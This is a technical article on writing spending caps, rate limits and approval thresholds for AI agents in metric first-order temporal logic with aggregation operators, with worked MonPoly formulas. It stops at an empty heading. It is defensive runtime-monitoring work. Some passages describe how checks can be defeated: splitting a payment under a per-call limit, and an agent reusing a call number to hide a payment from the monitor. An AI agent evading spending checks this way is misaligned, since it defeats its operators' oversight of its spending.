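# Writing spending caps and rate limits for AI agents in temporal logic with sums, counts and maxima

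## Limits on totals and the record they are checked against

A spending cap sets how much money an AI agent may pay out over a period of time, and a rate limit sets how many calls it may make. Both matter for agents that can buy things, issue refunds or use services that charge by the request, but they are easier to state in English than to define precisely. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order and timing of events. A rule written in such a language has one fixed meaning, and a program can check it against a log. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), extended with operators for sums, counts and maxima, is the member of this family suited to limits on totals.

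The motive for limiting totals is mostly financial. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, across 21 software frameworks. The collection does not show how common such cases are.

### Agents, tool calls and traces

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system in which a large language model selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside function, with named arguments. A call to a function that sends money, for example, names a payee and an amount. An observer can see the agent's trace, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines as the sequence of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. The trace does not include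 the model's internal reasoning.

A spending limit depends only on calls and their outcomes, so the trace can be reduced to a time-ordered record of them, in which each entry is an event. A payment has the form pay(i, u, v, a), where i is the call number, u the agent, v the payee and a the amount. The call number distinguishes payments that are otherwise identical.

An entry also needs a place in time. Its time point is its position in the trace (0, 1, 2 and so on), and its timestamp is the clock reading attached to it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for procedural rules on agents, records each step as a tool name, its arguments, the result and an index. The index gives a time point but no timestamp, which is enough for a rule such as "search before you answer" but not for a rule that mentions a day.

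Records of agent runs often lack the timestamps that timed rules need. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections of recorded runs used in security testing (AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge) and found that all three preserve the order of calls but none has real timestamps. They had to write their own logs to test timed rules. They propose that future collections record twelve fields per event, including a timestamp, the actor, the tool, the recipient and the state before and after. The list has no separate field for an amount, which a spending cap would also need.

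### Per-call limits, caps and rate limits

A per-call limit, such as $100 per payment, bounds the amount of a single call. A cap, such as $250 a day, bounds the total amount over a window of time. A rate limit, such as 20 calls an hour, bounds the number of calls over a window.

A program needs only the pending call to enforce the per-call limit. Most of the rules that developers now put on agents work this way. According to Kekatos and colleagues, typical rules deny a payment above a threshold or restrict the agent to a list of permitted tools, and checking them requires the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing agent safety and found that checking agents while they run is the most mature approach to enforcement, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

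Whether a call breaks a cap or rate limit depends on the calls before it. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rate limit that allows at most two operations of a device within six hours. In their log the device operates at hours 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40, and the checking program reports a violation only at hour 5, although that operation looks exactly like the others. A cap works the same way but adds up amounts instead of counting calls. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from fraud prevention, in which a user must not withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days.

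None of this strictly requires logic. An engineer can keep a running total in ordinary code, and Kekatos and colleagues concede that a rule engine with memory could carry out the history checks they study. They favor MFOTL because it makes rules easier to reuse and audit. Someone writes the rule once, in a language with a published meaning, and a general-purpose program evaluates it. With hand-written counters, each application has its own version of the rule in its code. A small trace is enough to show why the exact meaning matters, even for a limit as short as "$250 a day".

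Agent A has a per-call limit of $100 and a daily cap of $250. Over a Monday and Tuesday in January, New York time, it makes four payments to two payees, V1 and V2. The timestamps below are in minutes from midnight at the start of Monday.

| Time point | New York time | Timestamp | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 10:00 | 600 | pay(1, A, V1, 90) |
| 1 | Monday 14:00 | 840 | pay(2, A, V1, 90) |
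| 2 | Monday 23:30 | 1410 | pay(3, A, V2, 60) |
| 3 | Tuesday 00:15 | 1455 | pay(4, A, V2, 60) |

Each payment is under $100, but together they total $300 within fourteen and a quarter hours. Whether A has broken its cap is less clear, because reasonable readings of the cap give different answers for this trace. "A day" can mean a calendar date, which needs a time zone, or the 24 hours up to the present moment. A payment might count from the moment A requests it, or only once it has gone through.

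### MFOTL without aggregation

*SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection systems handle time, briefly traces the stages in which temporal logic developed. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators. MFOTL adds variables that range over data, so a rule can connect two events through a value they share. The survey's example is a process that reads a credential file and then opens a network connection within ten minutes. The rule specifies both the time limit and that the same process performs both actions.

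*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) defines a logic with few components. At each time point, a predicate such as `pay` stands for the set of events of that kind that occur then. Variables stand for values such as agents, payees and amounts. Formulas can compare two values for equality or order, combine statements with "not", "and" and "or", and quantify with "there is some" and "for all". These components form ordinary first-order logic, evaluated at a single time point. The temporal operators connect one time point with others.

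Timestamps never decrease from one time point to the next, but they may repeat. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains the checking program MonPoly using a log in which Bob and Dan each withdraw $300 at one time point and Charlie withdraws $2,000 at the next. Both time points have timestamp 20. Charlie's withdrawal comes after the other two despite the shared timestamp, but Bob's and Dan's have no order between them.

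The basic operator for the past is "since". The formula f SINCE[a,b] g is true at a time point n if g was true at some time point m, no later than n, with a timestamp between a and b units before n's, and f has been true at every time point after m up to and including n. Kekatos and colleagues use "since", without a time bound, in a rule for a building's heating. The rule treats temperature settings above 28 as violations except during maintenance. The exception is written (NOT maint_off()) SINCE maint_on(), which means that maintenance has started and no event has ended it. A rule that bars a suspended agent from paying would have the same form.

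"Once in the past" is a special case of "since". ONCE[a,b] g is true if g was true at some time point between a and b units ago, whatever happened after that point. If the interval starts at zero, the present time point counts too. In another test by Kekatos and colleagues, an agent may export data only if ONCE[0,24] consent holds for it, with time in hours. The log records consent at hour 0, exports at hours 12 and 48, fresh consent at hour 50, and an export at hour 60. Only the export at hour 48 breaks the rule.

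MFOTL also has future operators, but limits on totals do not need them. This is convenient because a formula about the future often has no verdict until later events arrive, and a program that must decide on a payment now cannot wait.

A formula about agent A's trace shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the operator wants to know when an agent pays someone whom it has already paid within the last six hours, or 360 minutes:

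`EXISTS j, b. (pay(i,u,v,a) AND (ONCE[0,360] pay(j,u,v,b)) AND NOT (i = j))`

The letters u and v appear in both payments, so both must have the same agent and payee. The earlier payment may have a different amount b, but its call number j must be different, since otherwise every payment would match itself.

At time point 0, the window contains only call 1. The only candidate for j is therefore 1, which equals i, so the formula is false. At time point 1, the event is pay(2, A, V1, 90). Call 1 lies 840 − 600 = 240 minutes back, inside the window, and has the same agent and payee, so j = 1 and b = 90 make the formula true. At time point 2, A pays V2 for the first time. Calls 1 and 2 went to V1 and lie 810 and 570 minutes back, outside the window, so the formula is false. At time point 3, call 3 lies 1455 − 1410 = 45 minutes back and also went to V2, so the formula is true again. MonPoly would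 report two matches, (2, A, V1, 90) and (4, A, V2, 60), giving the values of i, u, v and a. If the window were 60 minutes instead of 360, the same events would produce only the second match.

### Why Boolean operators cannot keep a total

For given values of its variables, a formula of this kind is either true or false at each time point, and a larger formula containing it can use only that truth value. For a particular agent and payee, ONCE pay(i,u,v,a) is true after one payment and still true after a hundred, so it doesn't track the number of payments or their total.

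A formula can still express small fixed counts by giving each call its own variable. "Three calls within six hours" becomes three call numbers, each under its own ONCE, with three statements that they differ. The limit of 20 calls an hour needs 21 call numbers and 210 such statements. Without variables, a rate limit over a window may have no plain MTL formula of any length. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) proves that counting within a time interval adds expressive power to MTL over sequences of timestamped events. The paper also cites a result that counting up to a fixed threshold adds no expressive power to LTL, although it makes some formulas exponentially shorter.

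Sums are harder to express than counts. The 2008 version of MFOTL can compare two amounts but cannot add them, so a formula for the $250 cap would have to list every combination of amounts that exceeds it. If the smallest payment is one cent, the longest combination it needs to list has 25,001 payments. Such a formula is possible in principle but impractical to write or audit. If a service charges fractions of a cent with no smallest unit, combinations can be arbitrarily long, so the list would be infinite.

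Past-time LTL cannot express some limits that change over time, such as the rule that a shop's agent must never refund more orders than it has sold. Suppose a formula with m subformulas expressed this rule. Which subformulas are true at the next time point depends only on the next event and on which were true at the last one, so the formula has at most 2ᵐ memory states. Among 2ᵐ + 1 histories, the first with one sale, the second with two, and so on, two must therefore end in the same state. Call their numbers of sales p and q, with p smaller than q. If q refunds follow in both histories, the formula gives the same verdicts on both, but only the agent with p sales has refunded too much, so the formula is wrong about one of them.

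This is an instance of a general limit. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) use past-time LTL to measure what a type of neural network can express. They note that this logic defines exactly the star-free regular languages, a class of patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. With an added operator that counts past positions, the logic can also express that a sequence consists of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's, which no machine with finite memory can recognise.

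MFOTL's variables help with fixed counts, as above, but not with comparisons between quantities that can both grow. Suppose all the sales and refunds occur at the first time point in the trace. The past operators then have no earlier time point to reach, and the formula reduces to plain first-order logic about two sets of events. Libkin's *Expressive Power of SQL* recalls a long-established result that no first-order formula can express which of two sets is larger. The database language SQL can make this comparison in a short query with COUNT. Libkin attributes SQL's extra power mainly to aggregation and grouping, together with arithmetic on numbers.

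One remedy is to keep the totals outside the logic. Elkoussy and Perez do this in AgentLTL, which keeps a record of statistics, such as the number of tool calls and tokens, separate from the trace and lets formulas refer to the finished figures. For a spending cap, however, the rules for which payments count, and over which window, would be set in the code that keeps the figures, so someone reading the formula could not see them. In their 2015 paper, Basin and colleagues put the arithmetic in the logic by extending MFOTL with operators modelled on those of SQL. A formula can then sum a user's withdrawals over 31 days and compare the total with 10,000.

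## Writing sums, counts and maxima as formulas

Basin and colleagues first presented the extension at a conference in 2013 and published the full version in 2015. It adds a single construct to MFOTL, which collects all the matches of a formula, combines them into one value and assigns that value to a variable. The general form is

`[ω_t z. ψ](y; g)`

and for a daily cap on each agent it becomes

`[SUM_a i, v, a. ONCE[0,1440) pay(i,u,v,a)](s; u)`

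For each agent u, this gives the sum s of the amounts it has paid in the last 24 hours (1,440 minutes). The round bracket after 1440 excludes a payment made exactly 24 hours ago.

| Part | In the cap | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ω | SUM | the aggregation operator, which turns a collection of values into one value |
| t | a | the term whose values the operator combines; it can be an expression, such as amount plus fee |
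| ψ | ONCE[0,1440) pay(i,u,v,a) | the formula whose matches supply the values |
| g | u | the grouping variables; each combination of their values has its own result |
| z | i, v, a | the other variables of ψ, which do not appear in the result |
| y | s | the variable that holds the result |

The result variable must not also be a grouping variable, and every variable in t must occur in ψ. The list z must contain exactly the variables of ψ that are not in g. Although ψ and g already determine z, the notation includes it to show which variables disappear.

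At a given time point, each combination of call number, payee and amount that makes the inner formula true for an agent A adds its amount to a multiset M, a collection in which the same value can occur more than once. The formula is true of A and a number s if s is the sum of the values in M. When there are grouping variables, M must also contain at least one value. At time point 3 of A's trace, the matching combinations are (1, V1, 90), (2, V1, 90), (3, V2, 60) and (4, V2, 60), so M contains 90 twice and 60 twice, and the formula is true only for s = 300.

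The other operators work on the same collection, M. If M(x) is the number of times x occurs in M, CNT adds up all the M(x), and SUM adds up all the products M(x)·x. MIN and MAX return the smallest and largest values that occur in M, and AVG divides SUM by CNT. A's four payments have a count of 2 + 2 = 4, a sum of 2·90 + 2·60 = 300, a maximum of 90 and an average of 75.

Most parts of the form have a counterpart in SQL. If W is a table of the payments made in the last 24 hours, this query lists the agents that are over a $250 cap:

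`SELECT SUM(a) AS s, u FROM W GROUP BY u HAVING SUM(a) > 250`

GROUP BY names the grouping variable, AS names the result variable, and HAVING contains the comparison that goes outside the aggregation in MFOTL. The main difference is that SQL has no temporal operators, so the definition of W has to include the time limits, whereas the formula contains its own time window.

MonPoly leaves out z and writes the sum as `s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,1440) pay(i,u,v,a)`, grouping by the variables after the semicolon. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic Extended Report*, describe VeriMon+, a checking program with a machine-checked proof of correctness. VeriMon+ instead drops the variables after the semicolon from the result and groups by the others. Read that way, MonPoly's formula would group by call number, payee and amount. Each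 payment would then have its own total, and no number of small payments could exceed the cap. The formulas below use MonPoly's notation.

### A cap, a rate limit and a largest payment

MonPoly searches for violations, so the formula for the cap describes a breach of it:

`(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,1440) pay(i,u,v,a)) AND s > 250`

In A's trace, s is 90, 180, 240 and 300 at the four time points, and MonPoly would report (300, A) at time point 3. In this formula, "a day" means the last 24 hours, so a cap per calendar day needs a different formula.

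The formula stays true as long as the total is above 250. If another agent paid one cent five minutes later, MonPoly would report A again, although A had made no new payment. To get one report per offending payment, an operator can add `AND (EXISTS j, w, b. pay(j,u,w,b))`, which requires that the agent is paying at the present time point.

The grouping variables determine what the cap limits. With u and v after the semicolon, the formula computes a separate total for each pair of agent and payee. At time point 3, A's totals are $180 for V1 and $120 for V2, so A stays under $250 with each payee. With no grouping variables, the formula computes one total for all agents together.

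A rate limit of 20 calls an hour, applied to payments, has the same shape:

`(c <- CNT i; u ONCE[0,60) pay(i,u,v,a)) AND c > 20`

`CNT` only counts matches, so `CNT a` would give the same result as `CNT i`. Only A's last two calls are within an hour of each other, so c never exceeds 2.

For the largest payment of the last 24 hours, with the per-call limit of $100, the formula is

`(m <- MAX a; u ONCE[0,1440) pay(i,u,v,a)) AND m > 100`

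Here m is 90 throughout. With a fixed limit, MAX adds little to the simpler formula `pay(i,u,v,a) AND a > 100` and is more of a nuisance, because one payment of $120 would cause a report at every time point for the next 24 hours. MAX is useful when the limit is computed, for example as a multiple of the agent's average payment.

### How equal payments merge

The matches of an MFOTL formula form a set, so each match appears only once. M can contain 90 twice only if two different matches supply it. In the formulas above, the call number keeps the matches different.

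If the log recorded payments as pay(u,v,a), without a call number, A's two payments of $90 to V1 would produce the same match, (A, V1, 90), and its two payments of $60 to V2 would both produce (A, V2, 60). The sum at time point 3 would be 90 + 60 = 150, half of what A has paid, and MonPoly would report nothing. The error has no upper bound, because an agent stuck in a loop could pay V1 $90 every minute of the day and the sum would stay at $90.

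Basin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user, Bob, who withdraws 9 and 3 at timestamp 5 and another 3 at timestamp 8. The plain formula gives 12 at both times, although Bob has withdrawn 15 by timestamp 8. In the log they use to explain MonPoly, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly correctly reports a total of $12,000 against a limit of $10,000. The total is correct only because their formula attaches the time-point index to each withdrawal. Without the index, the total would be $6,000, which is within the limit.

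Without call numbers, COUNT and AVG give wrong results for the same reason as SUM. The count of A's payments would be 2 instead of 4. At time point 2, when A has paid 90, 90 and 60, the average would be 75 instead of 80. MIN and MAX are unaffected, since repeating a value does not change the smallest or largest one.

Every repair attaches a value to each payment to distinguish it from the others. The 2015 paper uses the timestamp, which it obtains with a predicate `ts(t)` that is true when t is the clock reading of the time point. This gives Bob the correct total of 15 at timestamp 8. But equal payments with the same timestamp still merge. If A's log recorded only dates, the two $90 payments on Monday would share a timestamp, and the total would be 90 + 60 + 60 = 210, still below the cap.

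The paper therefore also suggests a predicate that gives the time point's position in the log, and MonPoly has one built in, `tp(k)`. Each time point has a different index, even if a coarse clock gives several the same timestamp. But one time point can contain several events. If an agent sends two $90 payments to V1 in a single step and the logger writes them into one entry, they still produce only one match.

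The position of `tp(k)` in the formula matters as well. It has to stand inside the ONCE:

`s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,1440) (pay(u,v,a) AND tp(k))`

There, k is the index of the payment's time point. In `(ONCE[0,1440) pay(u,v,a)) AND tp(k)`, k is the index of the current time point, which is the same for every payment, so A's total drops back to $150. MonPoly applies AND before ONCE, so the formula happens to have the right meaning without brackets. MonPoly's `-check` option prints the formula with the brackets it inferred.

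A call number also distinguishes payments within a single entry, if it is unique. If numbering restarts at 1 each session, a $90 payment to V1 in Monday's first call and another in Tuesday's first call are treated as the same payment. If one call pays several invoices, those with the same payee and amount share a call number, so each also needs an item number. The program that keeps the record should assign the numbers, because an agent that chose its own could hide a payment by reusing the number of an earlier payment with the same payee and amount.

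| What keeps payments apart | Total for A's trace | Payments that still merge | Payments that count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $150 | all equal payments by one agent to one payee | none |
| timestamp | $300 ($210 if the log has only dates) | equal payments with the same clock reading | one payment logged at two times |
| time-point index | $300 | equal payments in one log entry | one payment logged in two entries |
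| call number | $300 | equal payments under a reused number | one payment retried under a new number |

The last column shows the drawback of the repairs. Logs often contain duplicates, for example when a logger gets no confirmation that a message arrived and sends it again. A timestamp or an index makes the copy look like a new payment, so an agent could reach its cap without having spent the money. With a call number, the copy correctly merges with the original, so the call number is the best repair where the system can guarantee that it is unique.

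Even a unique call number does not help if the formula discards it too early. The formula

`s <- SUM a; u (EXISTS i, v. ONCE[0,1440) pay(i,u,v,a))`

gives $150 for A, because EXISTS removes the call number and the payee before SUM collects the matches. Sometimes this is what the author of a rule wants. To count how many different payees an agent has paid, the formula should merge repeated payments:

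`n <- CNT v; u (EXISTS i, a. ONCE[0,1440) pay(i,u,v,a))`

For A, n is 2. Unlike MFOTL, SQL keeps duplicate rows unless the query uses DISTINCT, so an engineer who translates a correct SQL query word for word into MFOTL can get totals that are too low.

Basin and colleagues decided against giving the whole logic a multiset semantics, in which a formula would have a number of matches for each tuple instead of being true or false. Their reason was that the logical connectives have no clear meaning for such numbers. For "f or g", one could take the larger of the two numbers or add them, but either choice breaks some familiar laws of logic.

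The logic uses sets everywhere except inside the aggregation operator, because counting repeated matches elsewhere would make ordinary rewriting of formulas invalid. Suppose that an agent has paid V1 once by card and V2 once by wire. "There is a payee paid by card or by wire" and "there is a payee paid by card, or there is a payee paid by wire" are equivalent in ordinary logic. If "or" takes the larger number of matches and "there is" adds up the matches for all payees, the first sentence has two matches and the second has one. If "or" adds the numbers instead, the two sentences agree, but "f or f" has twice as many matches as f. Negation is harder still, because if f matches a payment that occurs twice, "not f" has zero matches and a second "not" cannot recover the two. Since a set holds equal payments only once, whoever writes a rule has to keep them distinct.

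### Empty groups and infinite answers

A grouped sum has no row for a group without matches. If agent B has paid nothing in the last 24 hours, the cap formula gives no total for B, rather than a total of 0. Without grouping variables, SUM and CNT over an empty collection are 0, while AVG, MIN and MAX take a special "undefined" value that the definition doesn't specify. VeriMon+ also omits groups without matches, and each of its operators has a default value for the ungrouped case, such as 0 for a count.

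In SQL, a grouped query likewise has no row for an empty group. The documentation of PostgreSQL, a database system, warns that an ungrouped sum over no rows instead returns null, not zero, and recommends using the function `coalesce` to replace the null with zero. Only count returns 0 without `coalesce`.

For the cap as written above, a missing row does no harm, since an agent that has paid nothing cannot be over its limit. The trouble starts with formulas that combine a total with something else. Suppose that someone writes the cap by adding the new payment to the sum of those at least a minute old:

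`pay(i,u,v,a) AND (s <- SUM b; u ONCE[1,1440) pay(j,u,w,b)) AND s + a > 250`

If B's first payment is $300, there is no earlier payment, so s has no value and the formula is false. MonPoly reports nothing, even though B has exceeded its cap with a single payment. The version with ONCE[0,1440) avoids this problem because its window includes the new payment, so the group is never empty when there is a payment to check. A rule that compares an agent's refunds with its sales can fail in the same way, because an agent that has sold nothing has no count of sales to compare with.

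One can supply the missing zero by hand. If the log contains an event agent(u) for each agent that the operator has registered, this formula gives every registered agent a total:

`(s <- SUM b; u ONCE[1,1440) pay(j,u,w,b)) OR ((ONCE agent(u)) AND NOT (EXISTS j, w, b. ONCE[1,1440) pay(j,u,w,b)) AND s = 0)`

The list of registered agents is necessary because MFOTL's variables range over an infinite domain. If every possible name without payments had a total of 0, the result would have infinitely many rows.

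The formula inside an aggregation must also have finitely many matches. A sum over `NOT pay(i,u,v,a)` would have to include the infinitely many payments that did not take place. The 2015 definition assigns a special non-numeric value to such a sum, but a program could not compute it by listing the matches. The paper therefore defines a set of formulas, recognizable from their syntax, that always have finitely many matches. Roughly, a negation or comparison may only narrow down a formula that already has finitely many matches. For example, `NOT approved(i)` is not allowed on its own but is allowed in `pay(i,u,v,a) AND NOT approved(i)`.

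MonPoly checks a formula before it starts monitoring. It rejects the natural wording of a cap, "if s is the user's total, then s is at most 10,000", because every number that is not the user's total satisfies it. It accepts the formula for a violation, "s is the user's total and s is more than 10,000".

### Six fraud policies

Basin and colleagues tested whether the language suits realistic rules by writing six policies against bank withdrawal fraud. They chose the policies themselves, but the policies go well beyond a fixed cap. The versions below are adapted to agents that make payments, and they describe violations. Timestamps are in days, and call numbers distinguish payments, whereas the paper uses timestamps to distinguish withdrawals.

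The simplest policy, the limit of $10,000 in 31 days, is the daily cap with different numbers. A variant applies the limit to u only while u's flag is on, by adding the condition `(NOT limit_off(u)) SINCE limit_on(u)`.

In another variant, users set their own limits:

`(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,31) pay(i,u,v,a)) AND ((NOT (EXISTS k. limit(u,k))) SINCE limit(u,l)) AND s > l`

The middle part finds the most recent limit for u. It requires an event limit(u,l) at some time point and no limit event for u, with any value k, at any later time point. The last part compares the total with l.

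An agent with no limit event has no l, so the formula is never true of it and the agent can spend without restriction. The paper avoids this by assuming that every new account starts with a default limit. A lowered limit also applies to money already spent. If the operator lowers an agent's limit from $10,000 to $5,000 after it has paid $6,000, the formula is true immediately, although every payment was within the limit in force when it was made. If two limits arrive at the same time point, both count as the most recent, so the agent violates the policy as soon as it exceeds the lower one.

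These variants show how MFOTL differs from languages that have only sums over windows. The paper also gives the policies in CQL, a query language for streams of data that extends SQL with sliding windows. CQL has no counterpart to SINCE, so the version with the flag has to count how often each user has switched the limit on and off and compare the counts, which works only if the two kinds of event alternate. The version with limits set by the user has to store the time of each limit event as ordinary data and search for the latest. Plain SQL can express all six policies, but each query must do its own arithmetic on timestamps. MFOTL's advantage here is that its rules are shorter and easier to check by eye.

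A further policy compares a maximum with an average. A user's largest withdrawal in the last week must be at most twice the average over the last 91 days:

`(m <- MAX a; u ONCE[0,7) pay(i,u,v,a)) AND (g <- AVG b; u ONCE[0,91) pay(j,u,w,b)) AND m > 2 * g`

Because u appears in both aggregations, the formula compares each agent's maximum with its own average. If an agent makes ten payments of $20 and then one of $90, its average is 290/11, or about $26, and its maximum of $90 is well over twice that.

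The policy is weak for new agents because the average includes the large payment. Let n be the number of payments in the 91 days, m the largest and r the sum of the others. The largest payment violates the policy when m > 2(m + r)/n, or (n − 2)·m > 2r. With one or two payments, (n − 2)·m is negative or zero, so an agent's first two payments can be of any size. With three, the largest violates the policy only if it is more than double the sum of the other two. This early period would need a fixed per-call limit.

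The remaining two policies put one aggregation inside another. One requires that the average number of withdrawals per user over 31 days is at most 150:

`(g <- AVG c (c <- CNT i; u ONCE[0,31) pay(i,u,v,a))) AND g > 150`

The inner formula gives a count c for each agent u, and the outer one averages the counts. Agents with the same count enter the average separately because their matches differ in u. Under the rule about empty groups, agents without payments have no count, so the average covers only agents that made payments. If ten agents in a fleet of a hundred make 160 payments each and the rest make none, g is 160 and the formula is true, although the average over the whole fleet is 16.

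The last policy limits the number of peaks. A peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the user's average over the last 31 days, and a user may have at most five of them in that period:

`(c <- CNT i; u ((ONCE[0,31) pay(i,u,v,a)) AND (g <- AVG b; u ONCE[0,31) pay(j,u,w,b)) AND a >= 2 * g)) AND c > 5`

The AVG part computes one average g for each agent. The condition `a >= 2 * g` keeps only the payments that are at least twice that average, and CNT counts them.

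This formula compares all the payments with the agent's average as it stands now. Suppose that an agent makes ten payments of $10, then one of $40, then three of $100, all within the 31 days. When it paid the $40, its average was 140/11, or about $13, so the payment was a peak. By the end the average is 440/14, or about $31, and $40 is less than twice that. The formula counts three peaks. To judge each payment by the average at the time, one moves the ONCE outward, so that it covers the comparison as well:

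`(c <- CNT i; u ONCE[0,31) (pay(i,u,v,a) AND (g <- AVG b; u ONCE[0,31) pay(j,u,w,b)) AND a >= 2 * g)) AND c > 5`

This version counts four. The policy's English wording fits either formula, but the second seems better for detecting fraud, because under the first an agent can erase old peaks by making larger payments.

### Earlier aggregation in temporal logics

Other temporal languages already supported some aggregation, but for narrower uses. According to the related-work survey in the 2015 paper, Sistla and Wolfson proposed aggregation for database triggers in 1995, using two formulas to select the time points and a separate database query to select the values. Bauer, Goré and Tiu's 2009 policy language has a counting quantifier. Monitoring languages such as LOLA and EAGLE can compute statistics over a trace but cannot group them, so they have no direct way to keep a separate total for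 each agent. MFOTL's aggregation operator adapts one that Hella and colleagues studied in 2001 for first-order logic without time.

SOLOIST, a language for specifying how web services interact, is the closest in purpose. Bianculli, Ghezzi and Krstić describe it as a metric temporal logic with added operators for the number of events in a window, the average or maximum number per interval, and the average time between paired events. Its designers based the operators on a study of more than 900 requirements from research papers and the banking industry. Boufaied, Bianculli and Briand report in *A Model-driven Approach to Trace Checking of Temporal Properties with Aggregations* that more than 80% of the industrial requirements fit patterns that aggregate events, such as an average response time or a maximum number of requests.

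For the maximum, SOLOIST divides the window into intervals, counting back from the present, and takes the largest number of events in any interval. In an example by Boufaied and colleagues, the window is the last 20 seconds, the intervals are 6 seconds long, and an event occurs at seconds 18, 25 and 30. The maximum is 2 because the last interval, from second 24 to second 30, contains two of the events. A limit on bursts of calls could take this form.

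However, SOLOIST's operators apply only to single kinds of event, so they cannot count the payments that satisfy a further condition, as the policy on peaks requires. They also aggregate only the numbers of events and the times between them. SOLOIST could therefore express a rate limit of 20 calls an hour but not a cap of $250 a day, which requires adding up the amounts that the events contain.

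## Why splitting a payment defeats a per-call limit

A cap has to add up amounts because a limit on single calls does not bound their total. Under a per-call limit of $100, an agent cannot pay a $1,000 invoice in one call, but it can pay it in ten calls of $100, and a program that checks each call alone will allow all ten. In general, an agent can pay an amount X under a per-call limit L by making X/L calls, rounded up. If the rule permits only amounts under $100, the largest payment is $99.99 and the invoice takes eleven calls. Lowering the limit doesn't help much, since halving L only doubles the number of calls.

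Combining a per-call limit with a rate limit caps the total. If each call can spend at most L and a window allows at most N calls, the agent can spend at most N·L in that window. Limits of $100 a call and 20 calls an hour therefore allow $2,000 an hour, or $48,000 a day. An operator could choose limits that give a lower total, but keeping 20 calls a day within $250 would require a per-call limit of $12.50, and the agent could no longer pay a $90 bill in one call.

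Adding a cap C limits the total to the smaller of C and N·L. Agent A has a per-call limit of $100 and a daily cap of $250, so the cap is the smaller number when A may make three or more calls a day. The per-call limit is still useful because it limits any single mistaken payment to $100, and A needs at least three calls to use up its cap.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, use the same two limits in an example. A purchasing agent makes three $90 purchases in a day, each under $100 but totaling $270. They call this a cumulative sum violation, in which actions that each comply with the rule for single actions together exceed a limit that no step checks. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the point hardly needs one, since a per-call check gives the same result for the third purchase as for the first.

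A payment can be split without anyone intending it. Kurady and colleagues are concerned with workflows in which every component does its job and none is trying to evade a rule. For example, three employees might each ask the agent for a $90 item on the same day.

### Checking the total with the new payment included

An approval threshold, such as "payments over $250 need a manager's approval", has the same weakness if it applies to single payments. If it applies to a total, the total has to include the payment the agent is asking to make. If a program compares only the earlier payments with the threshold, it will allow a third payment of $90 after two others, because the earlier total is only $180. The total then rises to $270. In the worst case, an agent that has spent exactly $250 can still make one more payment of $100, so the total can reach $350, or C + L in general. Without a per-call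 limit, the total has no bound.

The correct test is s + a ≤ C, where s is the total so far and a is the proposed amount. The total starts at zero, every payment that passes the test leaves it at C or below, and a refused payment doesn't change it, so it can never exceed C. In a sliding window, old payments also drop out, which only lowers the total. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for a daily limit of 500 units. If a series of transfers adds up to more than 500, one of them must be the first to take the total past 500, and the check refuses it.

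The proof assumes that amounts are never negative. A recorded payment of −$100 would lower the total and allow another $100 of spending. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a framework in which one agent can hand work and part of its budget to another, accepted negative amounts. A parent agent with $100 could give a child agent −$50 and have $150 left. The next version fixed this.

In MFOTL, a window that starts at zero already includes the new payment. If an event approved(i) records that a manager has approved call i, the following formula finds payments that needed approval and did not have it:

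`pay(i,u,v,a) AND (s <- SUM b; u ONCE[0,1440) pay(j,u,w,b)) AND s > 250 AND NOT (ONCE approved(i))`

This version counts approved payments towards the total. Once a manager has approved a payment of $400, every other payment by that agent in the next 24 hours needs approval too, even one of $5. An operator who wants to limit only what the agent spends on its own authority can leave approved payments out of the sum:

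`pay(i,u,v,a) AND (NOT (ONCE approved(i))) AND (s <- SUM b; u ONCE[0,1440) (pay(j,u,w,b) AND NOT (ONCE approved(j)))) AND s > 250`

A check on the right total can still fail if it runs too early. Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering and treat it as a separate fault. In their example, an insurer must refer an application to a manager if the applicant's losses over the last five years exceed $250,000. The first document lists losses of $210,000, and the application passes the check. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but the insurer doesn't repeat the check and issues an automatic quote.

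Threshold laundering can be fixed by running the existing check on the total again, using the final figure. A cumulative sum violation requires a new check with its own running total, and someone has to decide whose actions to add together. A payment agent can have either fault. If it checks the cap against a quoted price before tax and shipping are added, the check runs too early, even if the running total is correct.

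*Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public purchasing in Colombia, found a pattern that resembles threshold laundering. A contract's value determines which purchasing procedure applies, but the law allows the contract to grow by up to half its initial value after the award. An addition of more than a few percent takes a contract from just below the tender threshold to above it after the choice of procedure is final. The study found that 48.9% of contracts just below the threshold later received an addition, compared with 44.1% of those just above it. Since additions are common on both sides, the difference of 4.8 percentage points is a better guide to the size of the problem than the 48.9%.

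### What tests of agents have measured

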